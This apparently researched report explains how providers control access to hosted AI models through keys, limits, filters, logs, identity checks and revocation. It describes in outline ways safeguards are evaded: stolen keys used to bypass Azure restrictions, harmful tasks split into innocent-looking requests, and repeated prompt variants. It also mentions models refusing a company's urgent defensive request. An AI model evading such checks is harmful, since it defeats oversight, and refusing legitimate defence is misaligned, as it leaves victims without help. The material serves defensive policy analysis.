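# Controlled access to closed AI models: authentication, request logs, rate limits, filters and revocation as safety measures

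## How a hosted AI model is served, and why OpenAI chose this for GPT-3

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 or Anthropic's Claude, consists mainly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run or alter the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. A developer that wants other people to use its model can publish the weights for download, or it can keep them on computers that it or a cloud company controls and answer requests sent over the internet. A model that users can reach only through such requests is called a hosted model, and developers of the most capable AI systems mostly offer them this way.

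Users of a hosted model send their requests to a company, the provider, which keeps the weights. The provider can check which account each request comes from, store the requests, limit their number, block some of them and close the account. It also uses these controls for billing and to keep its servers running, so it takes some care to work out what they do for safety.

### From request to answer

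Suppose a small firm sells software that summarises contracts but has no model of its own. Each time a lawyer uploads a contract, the software sends the text to a provider through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests between programs. Before returning a summary, the provider runs a series of checks. The sequence below is simplified, since some checks overlap in practice.

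The request arrives with an API key, a secret string that the provider issued to the firm. OpenAI's *API Overview* describes a system in which every request carries a key, and OpenAI counts the usage towards an organisation and a project within it. If the key is invalid or revoked, the server returns an error and the text never reaches the model. Revocation takes effect within a few seconds. OpenAI also rejects requests from countries it does not support, and customers can restrict access to a list of approved network addresses. These checks do not identify the person sending the request, so without such a list, a thief can use a stolen key until somebody revokes it.

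Next the server compares the firm's use with its quota. Providers count both requests and tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. OpenAI applies several limits at once: a short-term rate limit, the firm's prepaid credit, any monthly spending cap the firm has set, and a monthly usage limit that OpenAI assigns. These limits apply to the whole organisation, so all the lawyers in the example share one allowance. OpenAI says it imposes rate limits to share its resources fairly and to prevent abuse or overload, so safety is only part of the reason for them.

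A classifier, which is a model that looks for signs of prohibited use, then scores the prompt, and the provider decides what score is too high. Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, scores both prompts and answers in real time and filters them by configured thresholds. OpenAI has a milder option for a user who may be breaking its rules, which is to delay the start of the answer while it runs more checks. If the checks fail, the user receives no text.

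If the prompt passes, the model runs, which is called inference. The computer combines the prompt with the weights through a long series of multiplications, works out which tokens are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Inference does not change the weights. Microsoft describes its hosted models as stateless, meaning that no prompt or answer stays in the model afterwards. A model therefore cannot connect today's request with one the same customer sent last month unless another system supplies the earlier text. A provider that wants to detect patterns over weeks has to build that system separately.

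Many products display an answer while the model is still producing it, so the check on the output has to run at the same time. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that can stop an answer partway through; the stream then ends with a refusal marker. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the reply includes the policy area concerned, and the customer can usually still get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model. The block applies only to that request on that model, so stopping the customer requires a separate measure.

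The provider also writes a log entry. OpenAI gives each request a unique ID, which it returns to the customer for troubleshooting. Microsoft stores prompts and answers for human review, keeping each customer's data separate, and its reviewers look up flagged entries by request ID.

The company that holds these controls can be different from the one that trained the model. Microsoft states that OpenAI has no access to Azure customers' prompts and answers, even when those customers use an OpenAI model, so Microsoft is responsible for monitoring that traffic for misuse.

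### Five powers and how they depend on each other

The request path gives the provider five powers. In the table, an "account" is whatever unit the provider can tell apart, whether an organisation, a project or sometimes a single end user.

| Power | What the provider does | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Ties each request to a known account | Records, to connect a new account with an earlier one |
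| Record | Keeps requests, answers or data about them after serving them | Identification, to sort the entries by sender |
| Limit | Caps how much an account can request in a given time | Identification, because a user with ten accounts has ten quotas |
| Filter | Blocks a request or an answer because of its content | Records, to catch a harmful task that a user has split into innocent-looking pieces |
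| Revoke | Ends an account's access, or withdraws a model or function | An account to revoke, and records or filter results to justify it |

Filtering and revocation are easy to confuse because both look like a refusal to the customer. A filter can block even a new user's first request, but that user can try again immediately. Revocation blocks all later requests from an account, including harmless ones, and the provider must first learn something about the account. Rate limits apply regardless of content, so a thousand phishing emails count the same toward a quota as a thousand recipes.

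OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5 illustrates the practical consequences of the dependencies in the right-hand column. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. The filter gives OpenAI grounds for revocation only because OpenAI can count one organisation's results over time.

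OpenAI sees the contract firm as one customer and does not know its individual lawyers. It therefore recommends that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code that allows someone to trace activity to an individual end user. The code need not contain a name or an email address. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if suspicious activity crosses a threshold and the customer has supplied no identifiers, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access to the model. With identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, but the customer still has to keep that user from opening another account.

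When a provider keeps no record of requests, it has to rely more on filters. Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers after serving them, subject to exceptions. For these customers, OpenAI blocks individual suspicious requests to its cyber models, in addition to the measures it applies to everyone. Microsoft has a similar arrangement for customers with highly confidential data, in which it neither stores prompts for abuse monitoring nor has people review them. It warns that detection may then be less accurate, but gives no figure for the loss of accuracy. All of these documents describe how the controls should work, but none measures how much misuse they stop.

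### GPT-2: publishing the weights in steps

OpenAI had none of these powers over the published copies of GPT-2, its previous large model. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had about 1.5 billion weights and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI withheld the full model and published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights.

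Some AI researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, as MIT Technology Review reported that August. OpenAI called it an experiment. In May, OpenAI adopted the name "staged release" for publishing a family of models gradually, so that people had time to study each one before the next. It published a version with 355 million weights that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

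OpenAI spent the nine months looking for misuse of a model that ran on other people's machines. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. OpenAI found people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, but no sign that anyone had written the code to carry it out. The paper also notes that state-backed groups and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe.

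When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence of safety because the published copies sent no records back, so OpenAI could see only misusers who discussed their plans in public. One of its research partners, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that misuse was feasible by fine-tuning GPT-2 (training it further on selected texts) to produce synthetic propaganda for four ideologies.

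OpenAI had other reasons to release the full GPT-2 model. When its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version already in circulation scored 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to make little difference. Withholding it was also becoming less effective, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. But OpenAI could not reverse any of its releases. If serious misuse had turned up in December 2019, it could have warned people but could not have recalled any copies.

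### The GPT-3 decision of June 2020

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI launched an API for GPT-3, a much more capable successor to GPT-2, without publishing the model's weights. OpenAI first offered the API in a private trial for approved customers and reviewed each proposed application before it could go live.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open-sourcing the models. First, selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, models of this size were too expensive for almost anyone except larger companies to run, and a hosted service would make them available to smaller businesses. Third, OpenAI wrote that it is hard to predict how people will use a model, and that an API "feels inherently safer" because the company can adjust access later if harmful applications appear.

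Only the reason about misuse concerns safety directly. Revenue relates to it indirectly, because some of the money was meant for safety work. The cost argument, however, suggests that hosting could make misuse easier. If running a large model takes expertise and expensive hardware, that obstacle also keeps out small-time spammers, and a cheap hosted service removes it for them as well as for honest businesses. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues expected that someone would eventually build a public API for producing synthetic text at scale, and they called the prospect of easy tools in unskilled hands a substantial threat. Seven months after publishing the full GPT-2, OpenAI was running such an API, and its controls had to make up for the obstacle it had removed.

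At the time, the safety argument was a prediction. OpenAI promised to end access for uses such as harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), but it had little experience of doing so. In a March 2024 comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the developer. The argument establishes that hosting made the disruption possible, but not how much the disruption hindered the groups. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the argument because it makes its money from hosted access, though the same comment credits published weights with benefits for research and for people who want to run models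 locally.

### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, the Oxford researcher Toby Shevlane (2022) gave a general theory of what OpenAI had done. He defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The interaction must prevent the user from using the system harmfully, on purpose or by accident, and from getting around the restrictions by modifying the system or building another version of it.

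Shevlane calls restrictions on what people do with the system "use controls". Some are built into the software, as when a developer avoids teaching a model a dangerous skill, and others are procedural. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical texts from the training data, or it could vet its customers and reject anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Vetting leaves the model's medical knowledge intact for everyone else.

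The second requirement is needed because use controls do little if the user can remove them. Someone with the weights can retrain a model until it acquires the skill that the developer left out, and someone with the training code and data can repeat the training without the part that penalised unsafe behaviour. Procedural controls can be bypassed too, since a person who has rebuilt the model can give it to others without vetting them.

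Shevlane thinks a developer cannot meet both requirements by publishing only some of the material. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot could not produce text without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the full chatbot, including its offensive output. No amount of this kind of technical information allows only the good uses. The developer also cannot take the information back or stop one recipient from passing it to another.

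Shevlane points out that a developer can let people use a model, within limits, without giving them the file. In principle, a developer can control use even when the software runs on the user's own machine. Researchers have encrypted weights so that a model performs well only with a secret key, and have built networks so sensitive to changes that fine-tuning ruins them. Shevlane nevertheless calls structured access on local machines an uphill struggle. The user has the whole program, so a determined attacker may be able to recover the model from it, and the developer cannot directly see how people use it.

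Hosting gives the provider better control over both use and modification. The provider can monitor requests, set different rules for different customers, change the rules when it learns something new, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Users have no copy of the model to modify, but the provider can still permit some changes without giving them one. For example, Microsoft lets customers fine-tune models on its servers and can test the result for harmful responses before anyone deploys it.

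Hosting has limits. A user can train a new model on a hosted model's answers, which is called distillation, and Shevlane suggests quotas as one check on this. An intruder could steal the weights from the provider's servers. Some systems have to run locally, such as those in self-driving cars, which cannot depend on a constant internet connection. Hosting also takes infrastructure that many university laboratories cannot afford.

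One political objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that run the models. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on access. He adds that publishing the weights does not distribute power in the way people assume, because it lets each recipient use the model as they like but gives nobody a say in how others use it. The second point seems right to me about published weights, but it does not make a company's decisions any more accountable. Shevlane acknowledges in a companion essay, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, that OpenAI decided for itself which GPT-3 applications to permit.

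### Secrecy, staged release and safety training

People often confuse hosting with three other practices. One is secrecy, but how much a provider reveals about a model is a separate choice from whether it hosts the model. Thousands of outsiders can use and study a hosted model, which they could not do with a secret one. Researchers tested GPT-3's truthfulness and biases through the API, without the weights. They could not examine its inner workings that way, and Shevlane proposes giving approved researchers deeper access, for example by letting them send analysis code to the developer and receive the results.

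Staged release concerns timing. At each stage of GPT-2's release, OpenAI published a complete model, larger than the last, and gave up all control over it. Shevlane therefore does not count GPT-2 as structured access. The two practices can overlap, however. Solaiman and colleagues mention that some research partners used the larger GPT-2 models through a secure interface, which was hosting on a very small scale. In 2022, Stability AI offered a hosted version of the image generator Stable Diffusion as the first stage of its release and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

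Developers train models to decline harmful requests. This behaviour is part of the weights, so every copy of the model starts with it, but anyone who has a copy can train it away. The classifiers in the request path are separate programs on the provider's servers, and someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Hosting prevents users from removing either protection. It doesn't improve the training, so a user can still talk a hosted model into a harmful answer, which goes out unless a classifier catches it. But the provider can then adjust the classifier without retraining the model, and the change applies to everyone whose requests pass through it.

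## Establishing who sends a request

Rate limits, records and bans apply to accounts, so their effectiveness depends on how well the provider knows who is behind each one. Authentication in the narrow sense means checking that a request comes from a known account. People often expect it to also establish who is asking and why. A provider can be certain which account sent a request but wrong about who is using it, or know the user but be wrong about their purpose.

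### Key, account, person, purpose

A developer might run a study app with a million users on top of a hosted model. When a student types a question, it reaches the provider with the developer's API key attached. The key proves only that the sender has a copy of it. If the developer leaves the key in code on a public website, a stranger can send requests that the provider will accept as the developer's.

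If the key is safe, the provider knows that the requests belong to an account with a working payment method, but may not know who owns the account. People can open accounts under invented company names and pay every bill. Someone who has lost one account can open another with a new email address and a different card.

A passport check would establish the owner's legal identity but not her purpose. She might run the study app and write phishing emails, both under her own name. Purpose is also harder to check than the other three, because no document proves it. The provider can ask what she plans to do, look up her employer and read her requests, but even a correct judgement goes out of date when she changes her plans.

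Even an honest developer can't vouch for the million students who write the prompts, and the provider has checked only her identity. If she attaches a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, the provider can tell that the same student sent these thirty questions, though not who the student is. Without these codes, all million students share a single identity at the provider, according to *User tracking*, documentation from OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests on to many providers.

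The code's reliability depends on the developer who assigns it. OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but does not require them, and it cannot currently unblock one, so a student blocked by mistake needs a new code. Vercel is another intermediary, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* suggests that customers use a random code or a scrambled version of the username, and a session ID for visitors who have not signed in. A visitor who starts a new session would presumably get a new ID and a clean record. A dishonest developer could also invent a new code for every request, making one person look like thousands.

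### From reviewing applications to checking passports

OpenAI first screened developers by the purpose of their applications. In the mandatory review of 2020, it asked developers whether it currently supported the proposed use, how risky and how open-ended the application was, who its end users were, and how they would deal with misuse. Open-endedness mattered most for spam and propaganda, because OpenAI considered an application especially easy to misuse if it let anyone produce large amounts of text from any prompt. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping a person in the loop, restricting the topics, capping the length of prompts and answers, or monitoring use. By these criteria, a study app that answers only questions about the syllabus is safer than an app that accepts any prompt. In February 2021, OpenAI clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts.

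A review before launch can stop a bad product before anyone uses it. But the reviewer sees only a plan, and the developer can change the product afterwards. Reviewing every application also takes staff time, and by November 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using the API.

That month OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for GPT-3, saying its progress with safeguards had made this possible. The safeguards included models that followed instructions better and a free content filter for developers. OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live. It said it banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

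The review itself ended a year later in two steps, according to the changelog of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). From 25 October 2022, developers still submitted their applications but no longer had to wait for approval. On 9 November, OpenAI stopped asking them to register applications and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI now relied on detecting violations later instead of questioning every developer in advance, but neither the 2021 announcement nor the changelog gives a detection rate or other figures to support that approach.

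OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes the process, called Verified Organization, which unlocked advanced models for customers who supplied a government ID from a supported country. OpenAI had already announced that it would remove accounts it linked to users in China and North Korea. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, which slowed down anyone who wanted to replace a banned organisation but still allowed about four new ones a year per ID.

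OpenAI has since tightened the rule, and a person can now verify only one account or organisation, according to its *API Organization Verification*. Further attempts may lead to blocked access. The applicant photographs an original physical document and may also have to take a selfie, so that a stolen passport alone is not enough. For some products, OpenAI also verifies the business, using registration papers, tax numbers and evidence that the applicant is authorised to act for the company.

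Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, was unimpressed by the 2025 version of OpenAI's verification. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*, she pointed out that it verified organisations, not individual users, and that criminals could take over a machine that was already logging in and hijack its credentials. Sean McHale, an analyst at the consultancy West Monroe, compared it to the "know your customer" checks that cryptocurrency firms use against money laundering. Both comments seem fair. A document check makes it harder to return after a ban and gives investigators a name, but it does not show who is currently using the account.

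Location is an older criterion. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) reported that developers in Cuba, Iran and Russia, among other countries, still could not use GPT-3 when the waiting list ended in 2021. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and may block an account that uses its API, or offers access to it, anywhere else. A developer who offers access is therefore answerable for where her users are. However, a provider cannot tell from such a list who owns a company registered in a supported country. It would need company records to enforce a rule about ownership, and passports to enforce one about nationality.

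### Trusted Access for Cyber

In cybersecurity, the purpose of a request matters a great deal but is especially hard to tell from its text. A company testing whether a flaw in its own server is dangerous may need the same attack code as a criminal. OpenAI addresses this through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved users fewer refusals on security work.

In June 2026 OpenAI offered three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for work such as penetration testing, in which a customer hires people to attack its systems. On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two Daybreak tiers. Blue was meant for most defenders, and Red added models trained for security research, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

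By the end of November, OpenAI had refined the tiers model by model. In the table, "reduced refusals" means fewer refusals rather than none, since some safeguards remain even in Red.

| | Standard account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals, companies, governments | Businesses; no individual applications |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
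| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

OpenAI requires an individual who wants Blue to have a paid plan, an account with its strictest login settings and a physical security key, and then to pass an identity check. It turns away anyone under 18 or in a region where it does not offer the programme. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the company Persona carries out the identity check, which covers a government ID and signals such as the state of the applicant's device. Before approving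 anyone, OpenAI also considers the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. Even after approval, the reduced refusals stay off until someone switches them on for a request.

Persona connects a person to the account once, and the physical key protects every login after that. The key stores a passkey, a secret that signs the user in without a password and never leaves the device, so an attacker cannot collect it with a fake login page. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced in April that individual members with access to the most capable and permissive cyber models would need stronger logins from 1 June, which a passkey stored in software could still provide. From 1 September OpenAI required every individual in Daybreak to use a hardware key, although its support pages later gave existing members until 1 October. A member who falls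 below the standard returns to ordinary access and has to verify again.

These keys should make stolen accounts much rarer. They don't stop a verified member from misusing the model or lending someone the key, and a hijacked machine of the kind Litan describes is still a problem once its owner has logged in.

Instead of enrolling each employee, an organisation can attest that its single sign-on, the central login for its staff, resists phishing. Its administrators then choose which employees and software projects get the reduced refusals. OpenAI has checked the organisation and relies on it to know its staff, much as it relies on the study app's developer to know her students, though an employer also has payroll records and can fire people who misuse their access. Software that uses the API sends a key instead of a person's passkey, and a thief could copy that key. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI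 therefore also requires requests to come from approved network addresses.

For advanced cyber requests, Red approval expands what a user can get far more than Blue approval does. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, it published results from an internal test of such requests, which included bypassing a login and chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue made almost no difference because it switched off the filters around Sol, but the model itself was trained to refuse. The test is limited because OpenAI wrote it and because it counts whether a model carries out the request, not whether the attack would succeed against a real target.

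The figures suggest that a mistaken approval for Red does far more harm than one for Blue, at least for requests of this kind, and OpenAI's later rules are consistent with this. At the August launch, OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By late November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few had access as exceptions.

The checking process can also fail. OpenAI told some individual Blue members that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification, removed their access and invited them to reapply under current requirements. It apologised for what it called its own error, but did not say whether these members had passed a check they should have failed.

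### Small groups for the most capable models

OpenAI has at times chosen the users of its most powerful models itself instead of taking open applications. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported on 1 September that only a small group of "alpha testers" would get all of GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the companies. It planned to widen access through Blue once it was confident in the model's calibration, but in late November a Blue member still needed an organisation with Red approval to get fewer refusals from Astra.

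A provider can know a small group of users well, because it can talk to each member about the intended work and has few accounts to watch. But outsiders cannot judge whether it chose the members well, particularly when the list is secret.

Anthropic had restricted a release in this way a few months earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, Anthropic presented its Mythos model in early April with warnings about cybersecurity and said it would release the model only in phases. The first Mythos-class model for the public, Fable, came later with its own security rules. So Anthropic at first held back a whole model, while OpenAI released Astra widely and held back some of its functions. OpenAI's approach gives ordinary users more, but it relies more on the safeguards that separate them from the alpha testers, since both groups send requests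 to the same model.

The US government has begun to influence who can use closed models. The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, wrote that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026. The government was to approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during this preview. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company did not prefer this approach for the long term. The government had already forced Anthropic to take Fable offline after its launch, and Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reported that the administration was blocking foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced systems.

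These decisions concerned particular models. An executive order of the same month called for reviews of new AI models, which Semafor described as "nominally voluntary". Neither outlet mentions any requirement in the order that providers verify their customers. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* refers to "compliance and security measures" and cites no statute. For Daybreak, OpenAI refers to its own "current identity-verification and eligibility requirements". It has changed its requirements before, for example by dropping application review in 2022.

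### Stolen keys

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content on its Azure OpenAI service. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that the users had stolen the keys by collecting them from public websites, and that Microsoft sued ten people that December. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* summarises Microsoft's allegations that the defendants combined the keys with technical tricks to get around its restrictions, and made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. According to Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*, they also resold the access, with instructions.

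The keys in this case were genuine and belonged to real customers. Microsoft may well have known who those customers were, but that would have identified only the victims. Neither a stricter passport check at sign-up nor a hardware passkey would have stopped the thieves, because they did not need to log in to anyone's account. The address list that OpenAI now requires for GPT-6 Cyber would have been more useful, since a copied key fails when the request comes from an unfamiliar network.

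Authentication did not reveal who the thieves were, either. In its first complaint, Microsoft could identify one defendant only as "DOE 1". It later named him after its own investigation and discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which a party can demand evidence from others. Microsoft alleged that he appeared to live in Iran and controlled a website, code repositories and stolen keys that the group used. TechTarget's *Microsoft targets AI deepfake cybercrime network in lawsuit* reports that Microsoft named four people in all. According to Akin Gump, the developers were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. These remain one party's claims in a civil case, but if they are right, Microsoft needed months and a court's help to find out who had sent the requests.

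### Companies that pass requests on

Storm-2139 resold stolen access, but some companies openly pass on requests as part of their business. OpenRouter and Vercel, for example, let customers reach many models through one connection. The provider sees the intermediary's account and perhaps a safety identifier for the customer who sent the request.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbade customers to buy, sell or transfer API keys, but an intermediary can forward other people's prompts without handing over its key. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior review and approval for any service that lets third parties use its models directly. Infobae (2026) reports that this requirement applies to model routers and AI gateways, and that it followed OpenAI's disclosure of a July campaign that used thousands of accounts to extract a model's hidden reasoning.

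An app that uses a model for its own features does not need approval on that basis alone, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), so the study app is exempt. A product that is little more than a text box connected to GPT-6 is harder to classify, and OpenAI's reviewers will have to decide how open-ended it is, as they did in 2020. The rule in effect brings back the old review for the customers whose users OpenAI can see least.

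The policy contains no criteria for approval. It also does not require an approved intermediary to check its customers' identities or forward a code for each customer, although OpenAI could demand this during the review. People who sell stolen access will not apply for approval. However, the rule gives OpenAI a simple reason to close an unapproved reseller's account without first showing that any of the reseller's customers did something harmful. The rule is too new for there to be evidence of how well this works.

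In Daybreak, OpenAI goes further and forbids members to resell access or build it into products for their customers. This rule also has an approved exception. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a partner programme that lets security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco put the cyber functions into their own services. OpenAI then depends on those companies to know who is using the functions.

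### Whom the checks shut out

Every document requirement excludes people who lack the document. OpenAI rejects expired IDs, scans, photocopies and digital identity cards, so someone whose country has moved to phone-based IDs still needs a physical document. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether a Russian passport disqualified its holder everywhere or only in Russia, which matters to an emigrant who has lived for years in a supported country. In another thread, *Organization verification "Identity rejected" after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer working alone reported being rejected on the first attempt and given no option to try again. Two forum posts are too few to establish how often this happens, but they are consistent with OpenAI's stated policy, under which nobody can manually override a result and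 the applicant cannot learn the details behind it. Withholding the reasons makes it harder for fraudsters to adjust forged documents, but it also makes it as hard for honest applicants to correct mistakes.

Verification also means that users are no longer anonymous to the provider. OpenAI markets its strictest login settings to journalists and political dissidents, among others, who have good reasons to keep their names separate from their questions. Those settings exclude their conversations from training. But a person who joins Daybreak links their legal identity to a record of security research, and OpenAI may also store their prompts, because approval does not include zero data retention. For many purposes, a provider could use less identifying information. To limit or block a repeat offender, it needs to recognise the same person later, and a stable code is enough for that if the person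 cannot easily get a new one. The main argument for passports is that they meet this condition, because most people have only one or two.

Access controls burden independent researchers more than companies. Independent researchers have to buy a paid plan and a hardware key, cannot apply for Red, and have no employer to vouch for them. OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", so researchers need the company's permission to probe its models' safeguards. Places were already scarce in 2020, when OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic access programme and admitted a very limited number at first.

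Without the tiers, these same people might be worse off, because a provider that cannot tell a defender from an attacker has to refuse both or help both. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, and approved defenders can avoid some of those refusals. But approval takes time, which a victim of an attack may not have. When OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help with its defence. Forlini reported that the models refused and that the company turned to an open-source Chinese model instead.

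## What request logs keep, for how long and who can read them

A provider that logs requests can later work out what an account was doing. Logging became the subject of a public dispute in June 2026 because Anthropic told customers with zero data retention agreements that it would require their prompts to be stored if they used its most capable models.

### What a log entry can hold

A full log entry for one request from the contract-summary firm could hold everything in the table below, although providers differ in what they keep.

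| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Request identifier | Which request an alert or a complaint refers to |
| Account, project and safety identifier | Which customer sent the request, and sometimes which end user |
| Time | Whether the activity fits office hours or looks like a script running all night |
| Network address | Whether the request came from the customer's usual network |
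| Token counts | How much text went in and came out |
| Classifier scores | Whether an automated check found signs of prohibited use, and of what kind |
| Prompt and answer text | What the sender wanted and what the model supplied |

Everything in the log except the text is metadata, or data about the request. Metadata is often enough to show that something has changed. Suppose the firm normally sends 300 requests per working day from an office in Leeds. If 9,000 requests arrive with its key one Saturday from an unfamiliar network, the provider has reason to suspect that someone has stolen the key.

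The suspicion may be wrong. The firm might have hired a contractor to process a large archive over the weekend, which would produce the same times, counts and unfamiliar address. A reviewer who could read three of the prompts could probably tell whether they contained contracts or phishing emails. Metadata can also look normal during an attack. An intruder who sends ten requests a day during office hours, from a computer inside the firm, barely changes the numbers.

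Classifier scores reveal a little more, because the classifier runs on the text before the provider deletes it. But a score reduces a conversation to a category and a number, and a hired security tester may get the same score as a criminal. If the provider later builds a better classifier, it can't rescore prompts it has already deleted.

### An attack spread over three weeks

Suppose a thief has the firm's API key and plans to break into a hospital supplier. In the first week he asks how a remote-access product handles logins, and a few days later he asks for help with a script that lists the machines on a network. In the second week he asks the model to write a polite email from a new employee to an IT help desk. In the third he asks which events a security product records by default, and then how to compress and upload a very large folder. System administrators ask questions like these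 all the time, so a classifier that checks each request separately is unlikely to block any of them.

If the provider has kept the text of the five requests, its software can compare them and may notice that they follow the order of a break-in. If the provider discarded each request after answering it, the fifth looks as harmless as the first. At most, the provider would still have metadata for the five requests, which would not stand out among the 4,500 or so that the firm itself sent over those fifteen working days.

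OpenAI and Anthropic agree on this weakness. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, giving a shorter version of the example. In her version, somebody asks about a flaw in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

Some misuse that spans several requests happens much faster. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* mentions users who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Someone can do that in an afternoon, so one day of stored text might expose it. The document also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns, which are the stronger argument for storing text for weeks.

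### Thirty days, zero days, or someone else's cloud

Providers commonly keep prompts and answers for 30 days to look for abuse. The 30-day period predates the 2026 dispute. Stealth Cloud's *OpenAI data practices* says that when ChatGPT users switched off their chat history in 2023, OpenAI still stored their conversations for 30 days to monitor for abuse. Stealth Cloud is an anonymous website, so it is a weak source.

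The main alternative is zero data retention, which OpenAI promises to eligible API customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated checks still examine each interaction as it happens. OpenAI does keep an image for manual review if its systems flag it as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires the company to report apparent cases. Axios notes that people on OpenAI's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans cannot get zero data retention.

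When a customer reaches a model through a cloud company, that company may hold the log. Anthropic says that for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's own service for AI models, retained data stays in the customer's Amazon environment. For a different product, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the retained data itself. Who can read a customer's logs may therefore depend on the product it uses, even when the model is the same.

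### Anthropic's rule of 9 June

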